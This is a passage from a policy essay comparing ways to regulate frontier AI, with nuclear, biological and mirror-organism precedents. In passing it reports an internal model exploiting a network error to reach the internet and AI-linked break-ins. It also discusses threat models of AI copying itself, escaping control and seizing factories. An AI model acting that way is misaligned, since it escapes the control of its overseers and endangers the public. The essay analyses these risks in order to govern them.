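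The framework's liability rules are also narrow. They apply only to companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work and knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. They do not solve the problem of losses larger than any firm can pay.

### Licensed verifiers

An independent verifier is a private body that government licenses or recognises to check a developer's safety claims. Verifiers are central to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal under secretary would license them, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one. The verifier would continually assess whether the developer's safeguards and management kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

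*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same damage figures as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, some duties start at 10^26 computing operations. The thresholds for the top tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which about five companies would meet.

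A developer could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Like the fees that Trout proposes, these fines would come before any catastrophe, so the developer could afford them. But they would not depend on the size of the risk, and a company that expected to earn billions from a dangerous model might decide to pay them.

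The biggest weakness of private verifiers is that they may depend on the companies they check. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares them with the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis and were paid by the banks selling those securities. Anthropic's draft bill lets developers pay their evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results. That is not enough to make evaluators independent, because they have only about five possible customers. A verifier that worked for two of them would lose half its income if one moved to a more lenient rival.

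The government could reduce verifiers' conflict of interest by collecting their fees from developers and assigning a verifier to each developer. Lorica instead favors copying Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and has long tested how products fail.

### Licensing and an AI commission

Licensing would give a regulator the most control over developers. S. 2938 comes close to this. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme for systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying (Legisletter, *S. 2938*).

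The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An end date makes a bad rule easier to remove, but it is risky when the programme is meant to prevent rare disasters. Seven years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the programme was unnecessary, but its opponents would probably use them to argue for letting it lapse.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a new agency with about five members. It could investigate companies, demand reports, impose fines, write rules and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also license developers or charge them for its costs. The commission might generally have to weigh costs against benefits when it writes rules. It would then face the same problem as in the airlock example when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe.

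The table compares the main designs.

| Proposal | Who defines the hazard | Who examines | Who can stop the work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, with the developers | CAISI and private auditors | CAISI cannot | Before release |
| Anthropic, June | The law lists four dangers | An evaluator the developer hires | The government | Release |
| Amodei, November | The law, plus the developer's risk assessments | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government | Training, internal use and release |
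| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Resident federal examiners | Not specified | While the model is being built |
| *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* | The bill's definition of catastrophic risk | A licensed private verifier | Fines for violations | Continuous |
| Sunstein | The commission | The commission | The commission, in emergencies | Depends on its rules |

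### Affirmative safety

Anthropic's draft bill would let a model go ahead unless someone showed that it was dangerous. Under affirmative safety, the developer must first show that the risk is below a set level.

The regulator names the disasters it wants to prevent and sets a limit on their probability. The developer then lists the ways its model could cause one, such as by helping a terrorist or copying itself to computers outside the company, and presents evidence that each is unlikely enough. Independent examiners look for mistakes and for dangers the developer missed. The regulator makes the final decision and refuses approval if the evidence is inconclusive.

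Suppose the risk limit is 1 in 100,000 and the examiners can only place a model's risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The developer can release the model if the government has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. Inconclusive evidence may be the usual result for a new technology, so the burden of proof could matter more than the limit.

OpenAI's leaders have moved towards affirmative safety. According to AIAIAI.FYI, they think developers should prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems. But affirmative safety does not make a very low accident rate easier to demonstrate. It only decides who bears the consequences if nobody can demonstrate one. Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure two of the main dangers, loss of control and progress towards self-improving AI.

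The developer's argument could also be wrong. Suppose the developer calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in its reasoning, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. To show that it meets a limit as low as Russell's 1 in 100 million, the developer would need almost complete confidence in its own reasoning, so a strict regulator could never approve anything.

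A more practical version would require developers to prove narrower claims, such as that a model cannot reach the internet during a hacking test or that staff can shut it down within a minute. Examiners can try to disprove these claims directly. Tests of the first claim might have caught the configuration error behind three of Anthropic's break-ins. A regulator could approve a model on the strength of such tests, but would still not know the total risk.

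### What the nuclear analogy supports

Many of these ideas come from nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology or its history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is too different, mainly because it has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the danger.

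Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts for describing competition between countries and warnings about policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. One study in the review combines features of arms races and patent races, and finds that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. An AI inspection system could have this effect if passing inspection made companies overconfident.

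This defence supports looking to nuclear regulation for ideas, but it is not evidence that the same institutions would work for AI. Resident examiners would probably transfer fairly well, because a few companies do most frontier AI development and an examiner can watch their staff and read their records. Hazard categories would transfer less well, because inspectors can measure how much nuclear material a site holds, but a model's dangerous abilities may not appear until someone finds the right way to test for them.

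### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI. He had made a similar argument two months earlier. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had led to new calls for reform. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks big companies do not need to capture these rules because they originated them.

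Large companies can gain from rules that their smaller rivals struggle to afford. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. High thresholds protect the smallest companies from these costs, but not companies just above the threshold.

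A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is bad. DNA manufacturers would gain from compulsory screening, and so would the public. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own internal training, which a company would be unlikely to want if its only aim were to hold back competitors.

The details of a plan are better evidence of regulatory capture than who sponsors it. OpenAI's plan is more vulnerable to capture than Amodei's because it would have CAISI develop its tests with the companies being tested. Khan warns that if an agency keeps revising its standards, the company with the most technical expertise can keep influencing them. Her remedy is ordinary administrative law, which requires agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule.

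### Defining the trigger

Any of these systems needs a test of which models and activities the rules cover. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 6 × 10^24 in four years. An equally dangerous model would then fall below both Anthropic's threshold and the one in S. 2938.

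Abilities are a better guide to danger but are harder to define. Lorica asks whether a rule against self-improving AI would apply to a coding assistant that improves a training program, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan never defines "severe risk", even though several of its main duties depend on the term. In the related field of cybersecurity, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report critical cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report.

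Regulators could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating how companies work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For example, an auditor doesn't need to judge how dangerous a model was to check whether the company kept its hacking tests offline. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, thinks security requirements for training are the least controversial of the current ideas. In September, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network error to get limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its defences.

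Rules like these are easier to enforce, but they mostly cover known problems. A company could follow all of them and still build a model that was dangerous in a new way, so regulators would still need a broader power to act on whatever the examiners found.

### Independence from the president

Sunstein wants the commission to be independent to protect it from political pressure. But he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it so, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. The president could publicly promise not to fire commissioners without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recent loss of independence suggests that it would be fragile.

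A law could instead divide power among several enforcers. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in seek its fines, so a president who ordered federal officials to be lenient with a company could not stop every case. This would protect enforcement from political pressure better than the commission would, though states might disagree about what the law required.

State laws offer similar protection, but some federal proposals would remove them. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework. Khan also worries that Congress could override state laws too early. Congress could cancel them in a day, while CAISI might need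 years to develop its tests, and California's law would then stop applying before the federal system was ready to replace it.

### The case for resilience

All these institutions try to stop developers from causing a catastrophe. Microsoft wants governments to build resilience alongside compulsory testing, so that society is prepared to limit the damage if people misuse AI or safeguards fail.

Anthropic also recommends many such measures. It suggests defending against biological attacks by screening DNA orders, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and finding ways to suppress airborne infection. It wants governments to defend against cyberattacks by strengthening the software that the internet relies on and replacing outdated systems in essential services.

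Resilience is the best answer to the premise that one actor outside the rules is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example of ten laboratories, one of them outside the rules, making the other nine perfectly safe would reduce expected deaths by only about 8%. Vaccines and protective equipment that halved the deaths from any escape would reduce expected deaths by 50%, whichever laboratory was responsible. They would also help against natural pandemics, and they would not depend on a definition of a frontier model.

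Resilience offers much less protection against a disaster that society might not survive. Anthropic admits that its ideas for loss of control and automated AI research are less developed. So far they consist mainly of detecting escaped AI systems and building ways to contain them or shut them down. Protective equipment would be no use against an AI system that had taken control of the factories making that equipment. To prevent that kind of disaster, someone would have to stop the dangerous work before it succeeded.

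## Taking the most dangerous work out of private hands, or not doing it

A government can keep companies away from dangerous work by taking it over or by banning it for everyone. American officials faced this choice over atomic energy in early 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, led the group. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

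The consultants first considered letting every country develop atomic energy if it promised not to build bombs, with inspectors checking that it kept the promise. All five rejected this. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question employees of every rank. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were checking, and might not recognise a factory that used a new method.

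Instead, the consultants wanted an international authority to own the dangerous activities and do its own research. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems in making a bomb, which were obtaining uranium, turning it into bomb material and building the weapon, so even mining uranium counted. Countries and companies could still use radioactive material in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also run some power reactors under light supervision, using fuel with an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs.

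This division would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the authority could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal, and nobody would have to prove that the owner wanted a bomb. The consultants called such a mine a "red light".

The division between safe and dangerous work also depended on technology that could change. In an April statement included in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, said a country would probably need one to three years to build a plant for removing the fuel additive and make enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plant, it might need only months. The consultants had expected such problems. They wrote that this line "will not stay fixed", and wanted an authority expert enough to redraw it.

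### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and political adviser, to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* how Baruch had changed the consultants' proposal. He added penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council, and the United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the plan was in operation. The Soviet Union proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. The Americans feared that the Soviets would then build bombs in secret, and by the end of the year the talks had failed.

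Baruch's changes made agreement harder, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, but the United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the results. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that this asked the Soviets to reveal their uranium and their scientific progress, the only two cards they held, while the Americans kept their bombs. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have looked to Stalin like a threat to Soviet security.

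Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal on international control very much. After August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had warned that international control would probably end it sooner. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

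The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's uranium. Summerscales notes that uranium had turned out to be more common than experts believed in 1946, so owning every mine was no longer realistic. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That fits what happened, but partial enforcement did not stop India and Pakistan from building weapons after both had received help with peaceful nuclear technology.

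### The American monopoly

Congress created a government monopoly at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections. Researchers could own smaller facilities and borrow material, but never enough for a weapon.

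The monopoly lasted in this form for only eight years, until Congress let companies own power reactors in 1954. The government kept ownership of the fuel. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that Congress acted mostly to protect American prestige and technological leadership. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power, and one AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race". Nobody had shown that commercial reactors were safe. In 1954, a General Electric manager told Congress that accidents were possible however careful the industry was.

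Public ownership had therefore not removed the pressure to loosen the rules, which came from rival governments instead of rival companies. The new law also required the AEC to promote nuclear power, protect the public from it, and continue building weapons. Walker and Wellock conclude that these jobs proved incompatible.

### Mirror organisms

Sometimes the people best able to do dangerous work decide not to do it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. Some biologists wanted to try, partly to learn how life works and partly because mirror molecules might make longer-lasting drugs.

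In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might not limit them either. The group included Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create them or fund such work unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. Research on mirror molecules for drugs could continue.

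Scientists have since met in several countries to discuss which preliminary steps should also stop. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding certain dangerous research, including the creation of mirror organisms, but it does not stop companies from paying for the work themselves.

The scientists could act much sooner than a regulator, because Adamala only had to be convinced that the risk was not worth taking. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) points out that an American agency must usually give notice of a rule, respond to comments and analyse costs and benefits before it can restrict anything. An agency would struggle to do this for an organism that does not exist.

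Giving up mirror bacteria also required fairly little sacrifice. No company was selling them, and scientists could pursue many of the possible benefits with mirror molecules alone. The agreement will be harder to keep when a mirror cell is one year away instead of ten, and a laboratory that never agreed to it could build one.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Russell and two other leading AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and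 Yoshua Bengio.

Russell said this was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In practice, it would work as a ban as long as scientists disagreed about safety. It resembles affirmative safety, except that developers would have to convince the public as well as the experts.

The statement is harder to put into practice than the advice on mirror organisms, because biologists can identify a mirror cell but nobody can identify the moment when an AI model becomes superintelligent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. An enforceable law would probably have to forbid an earlier step that inspectors can measure, such as training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. The 1946 consultants did the same when they counted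 uranium mining as dangerous. Such a law would also forbid some harmless models and could miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power.

AI developers also have far more to lose than biologists did. Adamala gave up a research project, while the leading AI companies would give up the product their investors are paying for.

### Public and international AI projects

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies work with companies to train the most advanced models in facilities with strict security. The project would begin as a pilot, grow if it went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield also suggests an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, to check how each country regulates its developers.

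Under Belfield's plan, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. Countries need these chips, so they would have a reason to cooperate. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. To look for secret training, auditors could send randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge with a time limit. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

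This would work less well if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips or to spread the training across many small sites. Belfield acknowledges both possibilities.

In the discussion below Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested allowing research on artificial general intelligence only within a single United Nations project. Countries would see what the project was doing, vote on each major training run and have their own experts argue about whether it was safe. This would prevent a race between companies, but it would revive the argument over Baruch's veto. If every major power could block a training run, the project might never do anything. If a majority could overrule China or the United States, the overruled country might leave and start its own project.

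Public projects can also have very different aims. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would give the government more control over the work, but it could also make the work faster and more secret.

### Accidents in government laboratories

One of the worst known laboratory accidents happened at a Soviet military site in the city of Sverdlovsk. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped and killed at least 66 people, most of whom lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. An independent team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a detailed reconstruction in 1994.

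The Soviet Union had already joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, so the ban did not stop the work, and it gave the government another reason to hide it.

In June 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax to less secure laboratories because they thought they had killed it. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill. The CDC published an account within weeks and closed two laboratories. A year later, the US Army discovered that a laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax by mistake for about a decade.

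These accidents show that public ownership is not enough to make dangerous work safe. They are not evidence that government laboratories are more dangerous than private ones, because nobody has reliable accident rates for either. Openness probably mattered more than ownership, since the CDC could warn its workers at once, while doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without knowing what had happened.

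### Who checks the government

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, finds that American agencies largely decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough. Before a government laboratory in New York started a particle collider in 2000, it commissioned a report on whether the machine could create a particle that might destroy the Earth. One calculation put the chance at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the report called "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors later changed the limit to 1 in 100,000.

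Those figures were upper limits, and even the critics thought the real risk was small. But a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 80,000 expected deaths. When agencies regulate private companies, they often act on a 1 in a million chance of killing one person.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees commercial reactors but, with a few exceptions, not the Energy Department's own. Nationalising a reactor could therefore remove its outside inspectors. Johnson writes that while the department and its predecessors regulated themselves, they buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes, let millions of gallons of waste reach groundwater and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge. In the 1990s, an NRC task force recommended putting the department's sites under outside regulation, but the effort stalled.

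Johnson explains this partly by moral hazard. A successful experiment helps the careers of the people who run it, while everyone shares the danger. Lawsuits provide little control because federal agencies are immune from most of them and compensation would be useless after a global catastrophe. In 1997, opponents of NASA's Cassini probe sued to stop its launch because it carried plutonium. The judge checked whether NASA had considered the risks, not whether the launch was too dangerous.

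Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, wants courts to examine such decisions more closely. Johnson suggests that judges look for conflicts of interest, institutional pressure and safety arguments that rest on untested assumptions, which would not require them to settle the physics themselves. This could work for a public laboratory, but a court cannot review a secret military project that nobody knows to challenge.

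Governments also have short-term incentives. Tabarrok argues that a farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because exhausted land would sell for less, while a politician about to leave office has no such stake in the future. This is a good reason to doubt politicians, but it doesn't justify trusting companies. The price of a farm doesn't reflect damage to the neighbours, and a company's value similarly doesn't reflect harm that it could never pay for.

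### What a ban or a monopoly could cost

Strict control in one country may only move the work abroad. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country has enough bombs to retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Nuclear negotiators had also just seen what the bomb did to two cities, and they still failed to agree on international control. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that those negotiations are a single case from an unusual time.

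A ban could also lead someone to do the work in secret. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a deadly virus, for a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. A ban closes them all, but there is some chance that one reopens in secret, without proper equipment, and has a yearly risk of 1 in 100. The ban then reduces the total risk only if the chance of a secret laboratory is below 10%.

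People can also die because a technology is delayed. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett points out that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, a one-year pause would lead to 56 million deaths, and it would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.7 percentage points to make up for them. If AI would have saved only 1% of them, a cut of 0.007 points would be enough. Kokotajlo thinks a year's pause at the right moment could improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten points. Barnett doubts this, partly because he puts the total risk at not much more than 10%.

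A monopoly on advanced AI would also be dangerous in the hands of a bad government. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worries that rules strict enough to prevent extinction could lead to totalitarianism, or leave AI to governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, thinks AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supports a pause partly for that reason. A public project would have to keep the system it built out of the wrong hands. A ban avoids that problem because nobody gets the system, but enforcing it might require governments to watch data centres and laboratories closely.

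### When a ban is easier to enforce

An inspector enforcing a safety standard has to decide whether a laboratory's filters are good enough or whether an AI model's risk is below 1 in 100,000, while an inspector enforcing a ban only has to find out whether the work is happening. This is a great advantage if the forbidden work looks different from everything else, but otherwise it helps very little.

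A ban is also easier to enforce if the work needs something scarce or conspicuous, if few people can do it, and if cheating takes long enough for others to notice and respond. Governments will accept inspections more readily if the inspections reveal little about their other secrets. Finally, a ban is more likely to last if the people it restrains can get most of the benefits another way.

| Condition | Bomb material in 1946 | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
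|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work is easy to recognise | Yes, if all private uranium mining is illegal | Yes for the organism, less so for early steps | No, unless the law limits computing power |
| Needs scarce or conspicuous materials | Yes, as experts then believed | No | Yes, while it needs large data centres |
| Few organisations could do it | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes, for now |
| Little to lose by giving it up | No | Yes | No |

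A ban on mirror bacteria looks the most practical of the three, because so few people want to make them. Governments could pass one now, while no company depends on the work. A limit on the largest AI training runs would be easier to check, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. It would also be much harder to agree on. Most pathogen research is a poor candidate for a ban. Thousands of laboratories use the same equipment to develop vaccines and treatments, so inspectors would still have to judge each experiment, as they would under a licensing law.
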